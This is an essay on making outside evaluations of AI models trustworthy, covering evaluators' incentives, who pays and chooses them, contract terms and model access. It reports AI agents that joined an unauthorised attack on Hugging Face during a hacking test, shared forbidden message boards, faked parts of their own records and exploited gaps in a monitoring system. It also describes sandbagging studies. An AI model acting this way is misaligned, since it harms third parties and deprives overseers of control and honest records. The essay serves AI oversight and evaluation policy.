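The last row approximates random assignment. If someone other than the developer draws the next signer by lot, a critical report hardly affects who gets the work, and *q* falls close to zero.

Heavier penalties deter only up to a point, because a signer can't lose more than it has. An evaluator worth $3 million would sign the false result in the first row whatever the penalty, unless the chance of exposure rose above about 27%. DeAngelo's argument about size is sound on this point, since a large firm can lose more, but a large firm may also have more business at stake with the developer.

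In the model, the signer has already found the fault. But finding it costs money, and a signer who never looks closely has no known fault to hide. If re-running the exercises costs $200,000 more than a quick look, the threshold in the first row rises to at least $20 million.

The model also leaves out conscience, and many evaluators would presumably refuse a false result even if refusing hurt them. But good intentions may not be enough. Duflo and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. If so, changing the incentives might do little. A field experiment in India tested whether that was true.

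### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, ordered the factories most likely to pollute to submit yearly environmental audits. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the factory and the state regulator. As safeguards, audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors whose reports proved inaccurate.

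Hardly anyone trusted the audit reports. Among factories that disclosed their fees, the average was about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently reported measurements they had not taken.

For the audit years 2009 and 2010, Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for a random sample of about half of the 473 eligible plants in two regions. The research team randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, whom the plant had to accept. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges that never competed for audit work did unannounced "back-checks", re-measuring a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, so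 the half of the auditors who came closest to the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit and the worst quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system and found that the auditors' reports were often wrong. For suspended particulates, a harmful air pollutant, auditors reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% of them over it. Auditors put 73% of their readings in a narrow band just under the limit, where only 19% of the colleges' readings fell. A reading in that band makes a plant look compliant without attracting attention.

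Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. By a rough estimate from the published figures, a reading reported as within the limit had about a one in three chance of being over it under the old system, and about one in twelve under the new one. The share of violations that auditors passed fell from about two thirds to about one in seven.

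In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants where they had the new terms. This suggests that the terms changed how auditors behaved, and that the result wasn't just due to better auditors moving to the better-paid work. Plants under the new system also cut pollution. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

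This is the strongest evidence available on who should choose and pay an auditor, but it doesn't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced the changes together. They argue that each change depends on the others. An auditor could take a higher fee and still skip the measurements if nobody checked. Back-checks alone would do little while factories chose their auditors, since a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. And a randomly assigned auditor can't do the job properly if the fee doesn't cover its cost. Non-experimental evidence from the second year suggests that the accuracy bonus also helped.

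The reform did not end false reporting. Auditors still reported 39% of their particulate readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. The setting also differs from AI evaluation in two ways. Two teams that measure the same chimney within days of each other can expect similar numbers. This is harder with an AI model, because its score depends on the harness and the effort put into elicitation. Gujarat's regulator also punished polluters, and had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the study. A developer that loses a signature may have less to fear, so honest reports might not change its behaviour as much.

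### Bond ratings and factory audits

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. They used to sell these grades to investors, but in the 1970s they began charging the borrowers instead. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the ratings the two agencies gave the same bonds. While only Moody's charged borrowers, Standard & Poor's ratings were lower on average. Once Standard & Poor's charged borrowers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The increase came in bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker credit, where a generous rating was worth most.

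Comparing two ratings of the same bond rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the bonds themselves had improved, although the agencies were not randomly assigned to their payment models. Duflo and colleagues cite two other studies with consistent findings. In 2011, Strobl and Xia studied companies rated by two agencies, one paid by borrowers and one by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by borrowers plausibly had more business at stake, as the candour model predicts when *V* goes up. Griffin and Tang studied a single agency in 2011 and found that its internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team closer to the business. The difference between the two teams' accuracy predicted later downgrades.

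Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits risk repeating the mistakes of the credit-rating business, where before the 2008 crisis bond sellers could effectively shop for the rating they wanted.

Clothing and electronics brands also send auditors into their suppliers' factories to look for child labour, unsafe buildings and unpaid overtime. Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 such audits in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016). Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid instead of the buyer, and when the same individual had audited the factory before. This evidence is weaker than the Gujarat result, because factories that pay for their own audits may really have fewer violations. But a payer effect in three such different trades is unlikely to be a coincidence.

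### Fees, free credits and donations

Some AI evaluators charge the developer directly. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, generally asks for a fair market fee and refuses any payment that depends on the outcome. The evidence from Gujarat gives some support for charging a fair fee, since an auditor who is paid too little has a reason to skip the work. Refusing outcome-based payment also prevents the most obvious kind of bribe, but a developer can still pay in full for a critical report and never hire the evaluator again. Brundage and colleagues warn that when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they evaluate, auditing can turn into "rubber stamping", with or without conscious bias.

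Anthropic has accepted part of this argument while still paying one of its evaluators, Accenture. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could survive losing its evaluation fee, so it may pass that test. But in the candour model, a signer's temptation depends on how much business is at stake, even if that business is a small share of its income.

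Testing a large model takes huge numbers of requests, and free credits from the developer let an evaluator run tests that it might otherwise have to make smaller. The credits become a form of income, however, when the evaluator also uses them for other work. METR takes no money from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens" (credits for running models) for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Its founder, Beth Barnes, listed free access among METR's conflicting incentives in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. An evaluator could reduce the problem by using each developer's credits only to evaluate that developer's models, paying for all other use, and publishing what the credits would have cost.

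A signer funded by donations can forgo fees altogether. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, and CNBC (2026) reports that it took no payment from OpenAI for its report on the Hugging Face attack. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Its contributions in 2024 totaled $13.6 million, according to CNBC, though the new commitments may cover several years. The donors include the Audacious Project, Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and people at the trading firm Jane Street. METR also gets a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

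METR's *Why donate?* presents a wide range of independent donors as a way to keep its evaluations trustworthy. METR refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. When Barnes wrote her post, METR was still open to donations from such employees, provided they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

Under METR's model, the developer pays the evaluator nothing directly, but the evaluator could still lose its access, free credits and the standing that comes with them, which now make up *V*. It can't assess an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access. Funding also doesn't guarantee capacity. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Barnes has said METR struggles to hire enough researchers despite the sums it has raised. Donors have their own interests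 too, as Bak-Coleman's criticisms showed.

### OpenAI's money and FrontierMath

In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems so hard that the best models solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25%. Around the same time, Epoch added an acknowledgement to its paper that OpenAI had supported the benchmark. Many readers had assumed that FrontierMath had no connection to the companies whose models it tested.

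A contractor for Epoch complained on the forum LessWrong in January 2025 that mathematicians who had written problems did not know about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had stopped Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch. He called the lack of openness a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had access to much of the problem set and its solutions, and had verbally agreed not to train on them. Epoch later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them, and that Epoch was setting aside 50 whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

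None of this proves that OpenAI misused the problems. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but OpenAI had probably used more computing power in its December test, and the two tests used different versions of the problem set. The damage came from the secrecy, because readers who don't know that a developer paid for a test and has seen many of the answers have no reason to check whether that affected the score. In the candour model, keeping the payer secret lowers *p*.

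Epoch AI now commits to disclosing research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. When it chooses partners, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over what it publishes. Its *Funders* page lists OpenAI three times, for developing FrontierMath in 2024/25 and, in 2026, for a data audit of the benchmark and a verifier for a related set of open problems. Epoch gives amounts for most grants but not for its contracts with companies, and it may leave out engagements under $30,000. It also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks.

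The later contracts are also evidence about *q*. Epoch published a much lower score for o3 than OpenAI had announced, and OpenAI kept giving it work. One case can't show that developers generally tolerate unfavourable results, but an evaluator may sometimes overestimate how much business it would lose by being candid.

The late disclosure was easy to avoid. A signer can refuse any clause that hides who paid, and can tell everyone contributing to the test who is paying before they start.

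### Pooled and public money

Many proposals put a fund between the developer and the signer. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggest that leading AI companies each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this would be between $10 million and $50 million per company, in the same range as the average audit fee of a large listed American company. The fund would choose and pay the assessors. An independent nonprofit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund and set minimum qualifications for assessors. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

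The arrangement largely removes a single developer's power to reward a lenient signer, but it does less to counter interests that developers share. If the contributing companies had enough influence over the fund, it could start to favour evaluators whom none of them feared. A company could also keep paying while giving the fund's assessor very little access, and a voluntary fund would probably have few sanctions beyond expelling it.

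At this percentage, a small developer that spends $10 million would owe $5,000, far less than a serious evaluation costs. The fund could serve such companies only if larger ones subsidised them, and the proposal doesn't specify whether they would.

Governments can also fund evaluations in place of developers. Brundage and colleagues put the UK AI Security Institute's annual funding at £66 million and its technical staff at over 100, which makes it larger than most private evaluators. A developer can't threaten to end such a body's contract, though it may still be able to deny it access. Governments often can't match private salaries, and the unpublished NIST exercise shows that a public evaluator can have political reasons not to publish its results. Public funding also doesn't determine who chooses the evaluator. If a government paid but let each developer pick from an approved list, evaluators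 would still compete to please developers.

Insurers could also pay the signer. An insurer that covers a developer loses money if it underestimates the risk, so it wants an accurate report. Brundage and colleagues think this makes insurers a natural choice to pay for audits. But insurers have this incentive only for losses they have agreed to cover, and a misleading score may do harm that no policy covers. Koivula and Tlaie hope that companies with credible assessments will get lower premiums, but concede that AI risks, being global and systemic, are harder to insure than, say, those of the car industry.

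Brundage and colleagues also mention industry-wide levies, pools run by regulators and payments from businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. They don't recommend any of these funding models yet, because there is so little evidence on how they perform. That caution is fair for the details, but the Gujarat result is still a good reason to try a fund that both chooses and pays the signer before one that only pays.

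### Assigning the signer

No AI developer appears to have let a lottery choose its evaluator. In Gujarat the regulator could require factories to accept the auditor drawn for them, but a developer that invites a signer voluntarily can decline the one drawn. The field is also small. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that dedicated evaluation organisations had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI. A draw across the whole field might assign biologists to judge a hacking test, and a draw among the few evaluators with the right skills would keep picking the same ones. This repetition matters less than it seems, however, as long as writing a critical report doesn't change an evaluator's chance of being drawn again.

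Rotation is easier to arrange, but it can't replace taking the choice of assessor away from the developer. Koivula and Tlaie want assessors to move on from a company after a set period, which limits how much future work one developer can offer. The factory audits also suggest that a new auditor reports more than one who has visited before. However, Gujarat already had its three-year limit when auditors were inventing readings, and a factory that had to change its auditor could choose another lenient one.

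A developer that wants a single result signed could set up its own small version of the lottery. Before testing starts, it would pay a fixed fee to a neutral body, such as a university department. The fee should cover a full re-run of the test. The neutral body would list several qualified signers willing to work for that fee and draw one in public. The developer should not write the list, because it could choose only lenient signers. It would promise to accept the draw and to announce the signer's name whether or not the signer signed the result.

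## Agreeing who controls the findings

Even if a neutral body chooses the signer by lot and pays its whole fee, the signer has to agree terms with the developer before it sees anything confidential. If those terms let the developer rewrite the conclusions or block the report, readers will learn of a fault only when the developer allows it, however independent the signer is.

Both sides should settle the terms before testing, when neither knows whether the result will be embarrassing. Once the signer has found that the 38 should be a 43, any discussion of the contract becomes an argument about that number. The wording in this table is illustrative.

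| Term | Keeps the signature meaningful | Empties it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The signer may list questions the developer declined to include | The signer may not mention other questions |
| Conclusions | The signer writes them and has the last word | The developer approves the final text |
| Comments | The developer points out errors, and the signer decides what to change | The signer must satisfy every comment before publishing |
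| Redactions | The developer may remove listed kinds of secret, and the signer marks each gap | The developer may remove anything non-public, without a mark |
| Time for review | 30 days, after which the signer may publish | Until the developer has finished |
| Refusals | The signer may say what it asked for and didn't get, and that it declined to sign | All dealings stay confidential |
| Retaliation | No lawsuit or loss of access over a good-faith report | The developer may end access at any time without a reason |
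| Employees | Staff may speak to the signer within written limits | Staff need permission for each conversation |

### Comments, approval and redactions

A developer should see a draft, because signers make mistakes too. The developer might show that the five answers its scorer rejected were wrong, for a reason the signer had missed. The signer then corrects the figure or explains why it disagrees. If the developer has a right of approval, it makes that decision instead. It can withhold approval until the report says only that the scorer "handled some answers inconsistently", without ordering the signer to write 38. A signer that has already spent its budget has little to bargain with.

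A right to redact has much the same effect if it has no limits. A developer that may delete anything non-public can delete the 43, since only the 38 is public. The contract should therefore list what the developer may remove, such as source code and customers' names, and state that it may not remove scores or conclusions.

Readers also need to know when information has been removed. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a pilot that fell short of this. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information.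 The researchers could not independently disclose those redactions.

Keeping the details of a security hole private is reasonable, at least until the developer has fixed it. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not verified this. But readers of the summary can't tell whether OpenAI removed attack instructions or an unwelcome conclusion. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

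ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation department, makes openness the default, with three exceptions: datasets with dangerous contents, attack techniques that would help malicious users, and test questions that could end up in a later model's training data. The developer's trade secrets are not among the exceptions. It also suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer. A signer could accept heavy cuts to its public report more easily if a government institute held the full version and could confirm that the cuts were fair.

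### The case for secrecy

AI companies worry that evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals, according to two people who spoke to Reuters about negotiations with evaluators. The fear is reasonable, because an embedded evaluator may see a training method that took years to develop, and a leak to a competitor cannot be undone. The risk grows when the same few evaluators work for several competing companies. A leak could also harm the public if it helped a less careful developer catch up. Confidentiality can also help the signer, because a developer can show more to a signer it trusts to keep secrets.

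One of the two people described two precautions under discussion: having the developer's employees observe embedded teams as they work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The restriction on working elsewhere doesn't interfere with the report, but it reduces the availability of already scarce evaluators and makes each of them more dependent on one developer. Observation is more worrying if it extends to interviews, since few people will criticise their employer in front of its observer. A developer could have someone watch the evaluators' screens but stay out of their conversations.

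These precautions don't help when the finding itself contains the confidential information. A third person told Reuters that what the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information relevant to a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. Suppose a new training method has taught a model to hide its reasoning. The signer could call it "a confidential training method" and still report the effect. If the developer objects even to that, the contract could send the dispute to a neutral expert who is bound to secrecy and has a week to decide.

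### Deadlines and refusals

A developer may need time to fix a fault before attackers read about it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. Without a fixed end date, such a term can in effect let the developer block publication. If a developer takes six months to review a report on a model it replaces after four months, it has in effect suppressed the report. The contract could allow 30 days for comments and longer for the technical details of an unfixed vulnerability, but a corrected score shouldn't have to wait, because it doesn't help attackers.

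The right to announce a refusal matters because a developer could otherwise try one signer after another. In the earlier example, the stronger signer signed 29 of 200 wrong results and refused 171. Suppose the developers could keep those refusals secret and take the 171 results to a second, equally good signer. If the second signer misses faults independently of the first, it would sign about 25 of them. Readers would then see 854 signed results, of which 54 are wrong. The share of signed results that are wrong would rise from 3.5% to about 6.3%, although both signers did their work properly.

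### What the companies sought in October 2026

In September Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. But two sources told Reuters that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on, one person said.

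Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while they learned how its models operate and built a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

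Anthropic's answer concedes the most important point for new evaluators by allowing a veto over their reports. A new evaluator may well misunderstand a complicated system, but that justifies letting Anthropic comment on a report, not veto it. Readers also know the least about new evaluators, who are the least able to resist pressure. If Anthropic counts Faculty, its first embedded evaluator, as new, Faculty's reports could need Anthropic's approval.

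OpenAI's position is better, but it depends on what counts as "confidential" and "major", and the terms of its summer pilot were stricter than the practice it described. Reuters also saw a contract of a kind that AI companies already use. Such contracts can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If a contract defines everything non-public as confidential, the consent requirement in effect gives the company approval over what evaluators publish.

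Until there are common standards, evaluators have to negotiate their own terms. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for resolving disputes, talking to employees and publishing findings. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish its findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme doesn't meet Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI answers such criticism in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) by saying that it expects to deepen its relationships with the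 assessors over time.

### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. On 29 July 2026 OpenAI agreed to an investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had shared a message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. These agents seem to have joined mainly to learn how the test would score them. The report also details how the investigators worked and what they couldn't do.

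The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment and any collaboration. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the test itself had contributed. This question suited OpenAI because the answer might shift some of the blame to the test, but it was fair. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs could not be broken into in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

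OpenAI also set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. Agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but both matters were out of scope. The scope also excluded the effect of training on the behaviour, the possibility of a wider pattern, and the quality of OpenAI's planned fixes. According to The Decoder, METR had just argued that investigations of such incidents should look for root causes, while acknowledging that this could take weeks or months. The narrow scope doesn't invalidate the seven answers. Readers can see how narrow it was because OpenAI had agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work.

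The team was to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. It started with about 80 transcripts of agents' work that OpenAI had selected, and asked for more. OpenAI supplied about 200 others, but the full record of the message board, with 1.2 million entries, arrived late on the last day. The team wrote in its first draft that it could not draw confident conclusions.

OpenAI invited the investigators back for 5 and 6 August. They traced messages to the agents that wrote them and found that their transcripts covered only a minority of the activity. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and put the share at roughly 30%. On a third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI provided about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search, some of which the investigators already had. They then traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that produced them, and believed that agents in their set had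 written six of the other seven.

The team learned only on the third visit, from the late transcripts, that agents had managed to fake parts of their own records. It found this in about 7% of transcripts, and a report based on the planned two days would have missed it. OpenAI deserves credit for supplying the data, but the investigators' right to describe gaps probably helped. They had offered to go ahead with the incomplete data as long as they could state its limits, and OpenAI arranged the third visit to address the limits noted in their second draft.

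The investigators still could not query the model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted this model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could read what the agents had written but could not run the model again to test, for example, whether different instructions would have prevented the attack. To get through the transcripts, they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5%. It often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

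OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The authors paraphrased others and labelled the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some quantities and some context on how it had trained and used the main model. That context is clearly both secret and relevant to risk, because anyone trying to explain the model's behaviour would want to know it. The authors state on the first page that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. This is a good way to disclose redactions, though readers have to trust the authors about what was important.

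OpenAI commented on drafts between 2 and 24 August, and the authors revised them for structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. In a footnote, they write that they were "consciously aware" their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. That concern affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting, although they stand by their substantive claims.

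METR used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI, but the pressure the authors describe came from the possibility that they and other investigators would lose future access. They were right to disclose this pressure, but readers can't tell which sentences it softened. A signer could reduce this problem by leaving a dated draft with a neutral party before the developer comments, then publishing a list of the substantive changes it made afterwards.

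### Three dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He said OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In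 a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, the three researchers said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI's statement of 9 October appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. The company said a thorough investigation had found that the three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the breach of trust went beyond what their letter described. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said many of its researchers work with outside safety organisations. It declined to give details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

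Outsiders can't settle this on the public evidence. OpenAI's silence about specifics could reflect ordinary discretion or a weak case, and the researchers may not know everything the investigation found. Korbak feared, among other things, that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. That has not happened so far, since METR was among the four assessors OpenAI announced in November.

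The effect on other staff doesn't depend on who is right. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones for messages to outsiders. If employees withhold information, a signer will find fewer faults. The contract should therefore include a rule on what staff may tell the signer and a promise not to punish anyone who follows it. A developer could still discipline employees who broke the rule, but it would have to say which part they broke.

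OpenAI's November agreements deal with this partly through lists of pre-approved employees. Boise State Public Radio reports that if an employee who is not on the list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that employees "help you find your blind spots". She also notes that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list and can ask the company for statements about things they learn informally.

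A list tells the people on it where they stand, but an employee who has bad news and isn't on the list can't discuss it with Apollo in any depth without OpenAI finding out. It would be better to let any employee contact the signer in confidence and to protect trade secrets by restricting what the signer may publish. If the developer declines to confirm what an employee said, the signer should be free to report that it declined.

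### A legal safe harbour

A contract protects only the evaluators a developer has invited. Researchers who test a public model on their own may break its terms of use, for example by trying to make it misbehave, and could be sued or lose their accounts. A safe harbour is a commitment, in law or company policy, not to penalise people who do such work in good faith. It can offer legal protection against lawsuits and prosecution, and technical protection against measures such as account blocking.

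Many speakers at an October 2024 workshop wanted both kinds of protection, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said existing protections cover security testing, and that the law should explicitly cover tests for other harms, such as discrimination. Without that change, the law might protect someone who tricks a chatbot into revealing private data but not someone who shows that it gives women worse advice. Geiger added that real examples of research held back by legal fears would help the case. It is also hard to decide what counts as good faith. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, noted that professional security testers follow settled rules on whom to tell about a fault and when, but that AI had no such rules.

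Evaluators were still asking for protection nearly two years later, in the September 2026 letter. It had more than 200 signatories by the time of Reuters' October report. That month's White House accord didn't specify how to conduct outside reviews.

An invited signer can write a private safe harbour into its contract, in which the developer promises not to sue or cut off access for good-faith work within the agreed scope. The promise can't bind prosecutors or other companies whose systems a test might touch, so the scope should state which systems are off limits. A developer without much money can make the same promise to uninvited researchers by publishing it on its website, along with an address for reporting faults.

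## Giving the signer enough access

A signer with the right to publish every finding still needs enough access to find anything. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the depth of access for outside assessors as a central difficulty, with little consensus on how to run their assessments. How much access a signer needs depends on the claim. It needs enough to repeat the test before signing a result of 38 out of 100. It needs much more to sign a statement that the model can't break into a real network, because it has to rule out abilities that the test failed to bring out.

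### What each kind of access shows

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides an evaluator's access into model access, information about the model, and time. It grades model access as black-box (outputs only), grey-box (some internal values as well) or white-box (full access, including the ability to change the model's internals).

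A signer who sees only a model's outputs can re-run a benchmark or prove that the model can do something, such as break into a system, since one success is enough. But the outputs depend on which version of the model the signer gets. Companies train public models to refuse dangerous requests and add separate programs, called classifiers, to block whatever gets through, so a low hacking score might show only that these safeguards work. Charnock and colleagues therefore include in black-box access several things that ordinary customers don't get: a "helpful-only" version trained without refusals, a switch to turn off the classifiers, earlier checkpoints, and the model's raw reasoning. With these, the signer could tell whether the 62 unsolved exercises were refusals or real failures.

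Access to token probabilities lets a signer measure a model more precisely. A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or part of one) a probability and then picking a token. If a model has a 30% chance of answering a multiple-choice question correctly, a signer that sees the probabilities can read off that figure after asking once, while one that sees only the answers would still have a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points after asking 100 times. The probabilities help less with a hacking exercise that takes hundreds of steps.

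Activations are the values a model computes internally as it processes a prompt. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to recognise patterns in them, such as those that distinguish honest from dishonest answers. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, compare testing without access to a model's internals to doing biology without a microscope. They match more than a dozen kinds of test to the access each one requires. For example, evaluators who can measure how sensitive an output is to each part of the input can search for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model behave differently.

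A signer can fine-tune a model without being given its weights, the numbers that the model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can copy the model. Fine-tuning means training the model a little further on chosen examples, and it can draw out abilities that don't appear through prompting. The signer can send its examples to the developer's servers and test the fine-tuned model there.

Information helps the signer decide what to test and how to read the results. If the training data contained solutions to the hacking exercises, the 38 may partly reflect memorization. The developer's logs and reports can reveal a bad run that it left out of the system card. With the least access, the signer gets only yes-or-no answers from the developer. OpenAI once gave METR an attestation that METR's findings didn't contradict its internal results. This is better than no information, but METR still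 has to rely on OpenAI's word.

Some claims concern the company more than the model, and prompting the model can't test them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot from March 2026 in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The pilot revealed several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about. Finding them required access to live systems. Access to staff also helps, because they can often explain why a documented safeguard isn't running.

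With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. During a longer window, though, the developer may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one the signer tested. The signer also needs enough compute, because if the developer limits how many requests the signer can send, the sample may be too small to support firm conclusions.

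The January paper combines these elements into three access levels. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, which might suit a minor update. AL2, for models with a large jump in ability, adds fine-tuning, token probabilities and a detailed account of the developer's own tests. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is clearly feasible for leading companies. AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. The researchers knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

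### A score needs less than a claim of absence

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) sorts safety claims by the evidence they need. Outputs are enough to show that a model has an ability or to measure its bias, but not to show that it has no hidden objective or never deceives anyone, because a model that hides a trait during testing leaves the same record as a model without it.

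Even if nothing is hidden, a signer needs a great many tests to support a claim that dangerous responses are absent. If a signer makes 3,000 attempts to provoke a dangerous response and gets none, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A product that handles a million such requests a day could still give almost 1,000 dangerous responses daily. The calculation also applies only to requests like the ones the signer tried.

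The problem is much worse when a model conceals what it can do, which is called sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic tested whether auditors could detect it. One team prepared five models, some of them trained to underperform on certain tests. The auditing team, using transcripts, prompts and probes, classified only one of the five correctly and wrongly flagged every model that was not sandbagging. When the auditors were also allowed to fine-tune the models, they identified a sandbagging model they had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly.

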